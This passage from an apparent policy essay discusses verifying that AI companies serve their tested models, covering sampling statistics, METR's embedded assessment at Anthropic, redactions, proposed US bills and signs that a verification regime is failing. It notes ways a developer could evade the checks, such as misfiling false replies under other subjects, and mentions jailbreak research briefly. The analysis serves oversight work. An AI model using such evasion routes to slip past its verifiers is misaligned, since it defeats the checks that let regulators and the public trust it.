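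A hardware error could still change a word. To distinguish this from fraud, the verifier can feed the recorded reply back into the tested model and check, at each word, whether the model would have produced the same one. An isolated error produces one mismatch, while a different model produces many. When Solberg converted a model for his proof system, even that close copy predicted a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions, which would be about 70 mismatches in a reply of 500 tokens.

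The agency should be careful about what it concludes from a clean sample. If the service sends ten million replies a month, 2 per cent of them is 200,000 false replies, and there is a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. If only one reply in 1,000 is false, 150 checks find one with a probability of about 14 per cent. Repeating the draw every month for a year raises this to

1 − 0.999^1800 ≈ 0.83,

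which is good enough to deter a company from saving money with a cheaper model, but not to stop a few dangerous answers.

A second sample drawn from the riskiest subjects would help expose fraud there. If 5,000 replies a month concern dangerous biology and 100 of them are false, checking 150 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false reply. The verifiers would have to sort the replies by subject themselves, since the developer could otherwise file the false ones under another subject.

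### Assessors inside the companies

Some AI companies now let outsiders examine evidence that no cryptographic proof covers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company shows it to evaluators who publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

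People with this kind of access can disagree with a company about matters of judgment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No proof system could have produced that finding, because it required people to weigh ambiguous evidence.

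The public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent removal, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation. Redactions had mattered less in the spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

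Cryptography could make such redactions easier to challenge later. METR could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report before the company removed anything. If a court or parliamentary committee later obtained the full text, it could confirm that nobody had changed it since.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Other critics object to the evaluators' politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for links to effective altruism,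 a movement that has long warned about the dangers of AI. These criticisms don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning is some evidence of independent judgment. But METR is not an independent verifier in the strict sense, because Anthropic chose and equipped it.

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas such as deception and cyberattacks. The outside teams use their own methods, and OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but people who only test a model learn less about the company than METR's staff can in Anthropic's offices.

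Three American bills would make outside assessment compulsory or give it legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. These two bills rely on independent verification organisations rather than government testers. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. At least one developer, OpenAI, supports mandatory reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent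 audits of AI models*.

| | Who chooses the checker | Can the company end the check? | Who can withhold findings | Can it notice an unexpected problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic, by redaction | Yes |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | The government | Not lawfully | Probably the government | Yes |
| Published proofs | Anyone may check | It can stop producing them, but people will notice | Nobody, once they are public | No |

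Government evaluators are the easiest to defend on democratic grounds, because voters can replace the people who appoint them and a company cannot send them away. They could still come under political pressure, for instance to approve a model that the government wants to use. Cryptographic evidence would help by giving the opposition something to check that does not come from the government's staff.

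### Whether open proofs are more democratic

The first argument for open proofs is that a minister, an opposition member and a foreign critic can all examine the same proof without a security clearance or the company's permission. By contrast, American legislators had to vote on the Iran agreement without reading the arrangements for Parchin, and the public will probably never see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Most citizens will never check a proof, but a newspaper or trade union that suspects fraud can hire someone to do it.

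Open proofs also limit the power of the inspectors. An official with full access to an AI company could read users' conversations, leak trade secrets or favour a competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power. A zero-knowledge proof reveals to the state only the fact it asked about. People who fear their government more than they fear AI companies have good reason to prefer such proofs.

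The opposing case is that proofs can lend authority to rules nobody voted on. If an industry body writes a weak test and a ministry adopts it without debate, each valid proof still associates the test with mathematical certainty. Secret inspection can also enforce such rules, so this is no reason to prefer it. But inspectors can report that they think a test is useless, whereas proofs will remain valid however weak the test is.

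Proofs may also influence which rules governments adopt. A company can feasibly prove that it serves the tested weights, but nobody knows how to prove that a chatbot does not make lonely people dependent on it. Officials who want clear results may gradually choose rules that a machine can check and neglect harms that take human judgment to assess. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that would achieve a policy's aims as a separate, unsolved problem. A rule also becomes harder to change once developers have built expensive circuits around it, and they will complain to any parliament that tries to change it.

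On balance, open proofs seem more democratic than secret inspection for enforcing a rule that a legislature has chosen and can easily change, but they do not make the choice of the rule any more democratic. A parliament that adopts them should therefore keep some human assessors, whose job includes reporting harms that the provable rules leave out, and should debate the test itself when the rule comes up for renewal.

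### Signs that a regime is failing

A long period without alarms may mean that the developer is honest or that the checks don't work. The national audit office can test the checks by occasionally giving verifiers a practice batch that looks real but contains a few replies from a different model. A verifier that re-runs every reply in the batch should catch them all. If it misses any, or if the agency refuses to allow such tests, the clean reports deserve little confidence.

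Missing evidence is another warning sign. If the developer fails to supply proofs for one in 1,000 sampled replies this year and one in 50 next year, "technical faults" is not a sufficient explanation, particularly if the replies without proofs concern dangerous subjects. It is also a warning sign when redactions cover more of each report, or when emergency changes to the proof system become routine and the public explanations for them arrive late.

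The verifiers may also become less independent without anyone intending it. Over a few years, all three might switch to the same software library to save money, or start hiring from the developer. If one verifier loses its contract after reporting bad news, the others will notice and may hesitate to report problems themselves.

The test can also go out of date. If every model passes while outside researchers keep publishing ways to get dangerous answers from these models, the agency is enforcing a rule that no longer protects the public.

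Public arguments are further evidence of whether people accept the regime. A developer that has lost its certificate may complain that the pass mark is too strict, and a campaign group may complain that it is too lenient. Both can take that dispute to parliament. But if they instead start claiming that the agency faked the checks, and the verifiers they nominated cannot persuade them otherwise, the regime has lost the acceptance it needs, even if every proof is valid.
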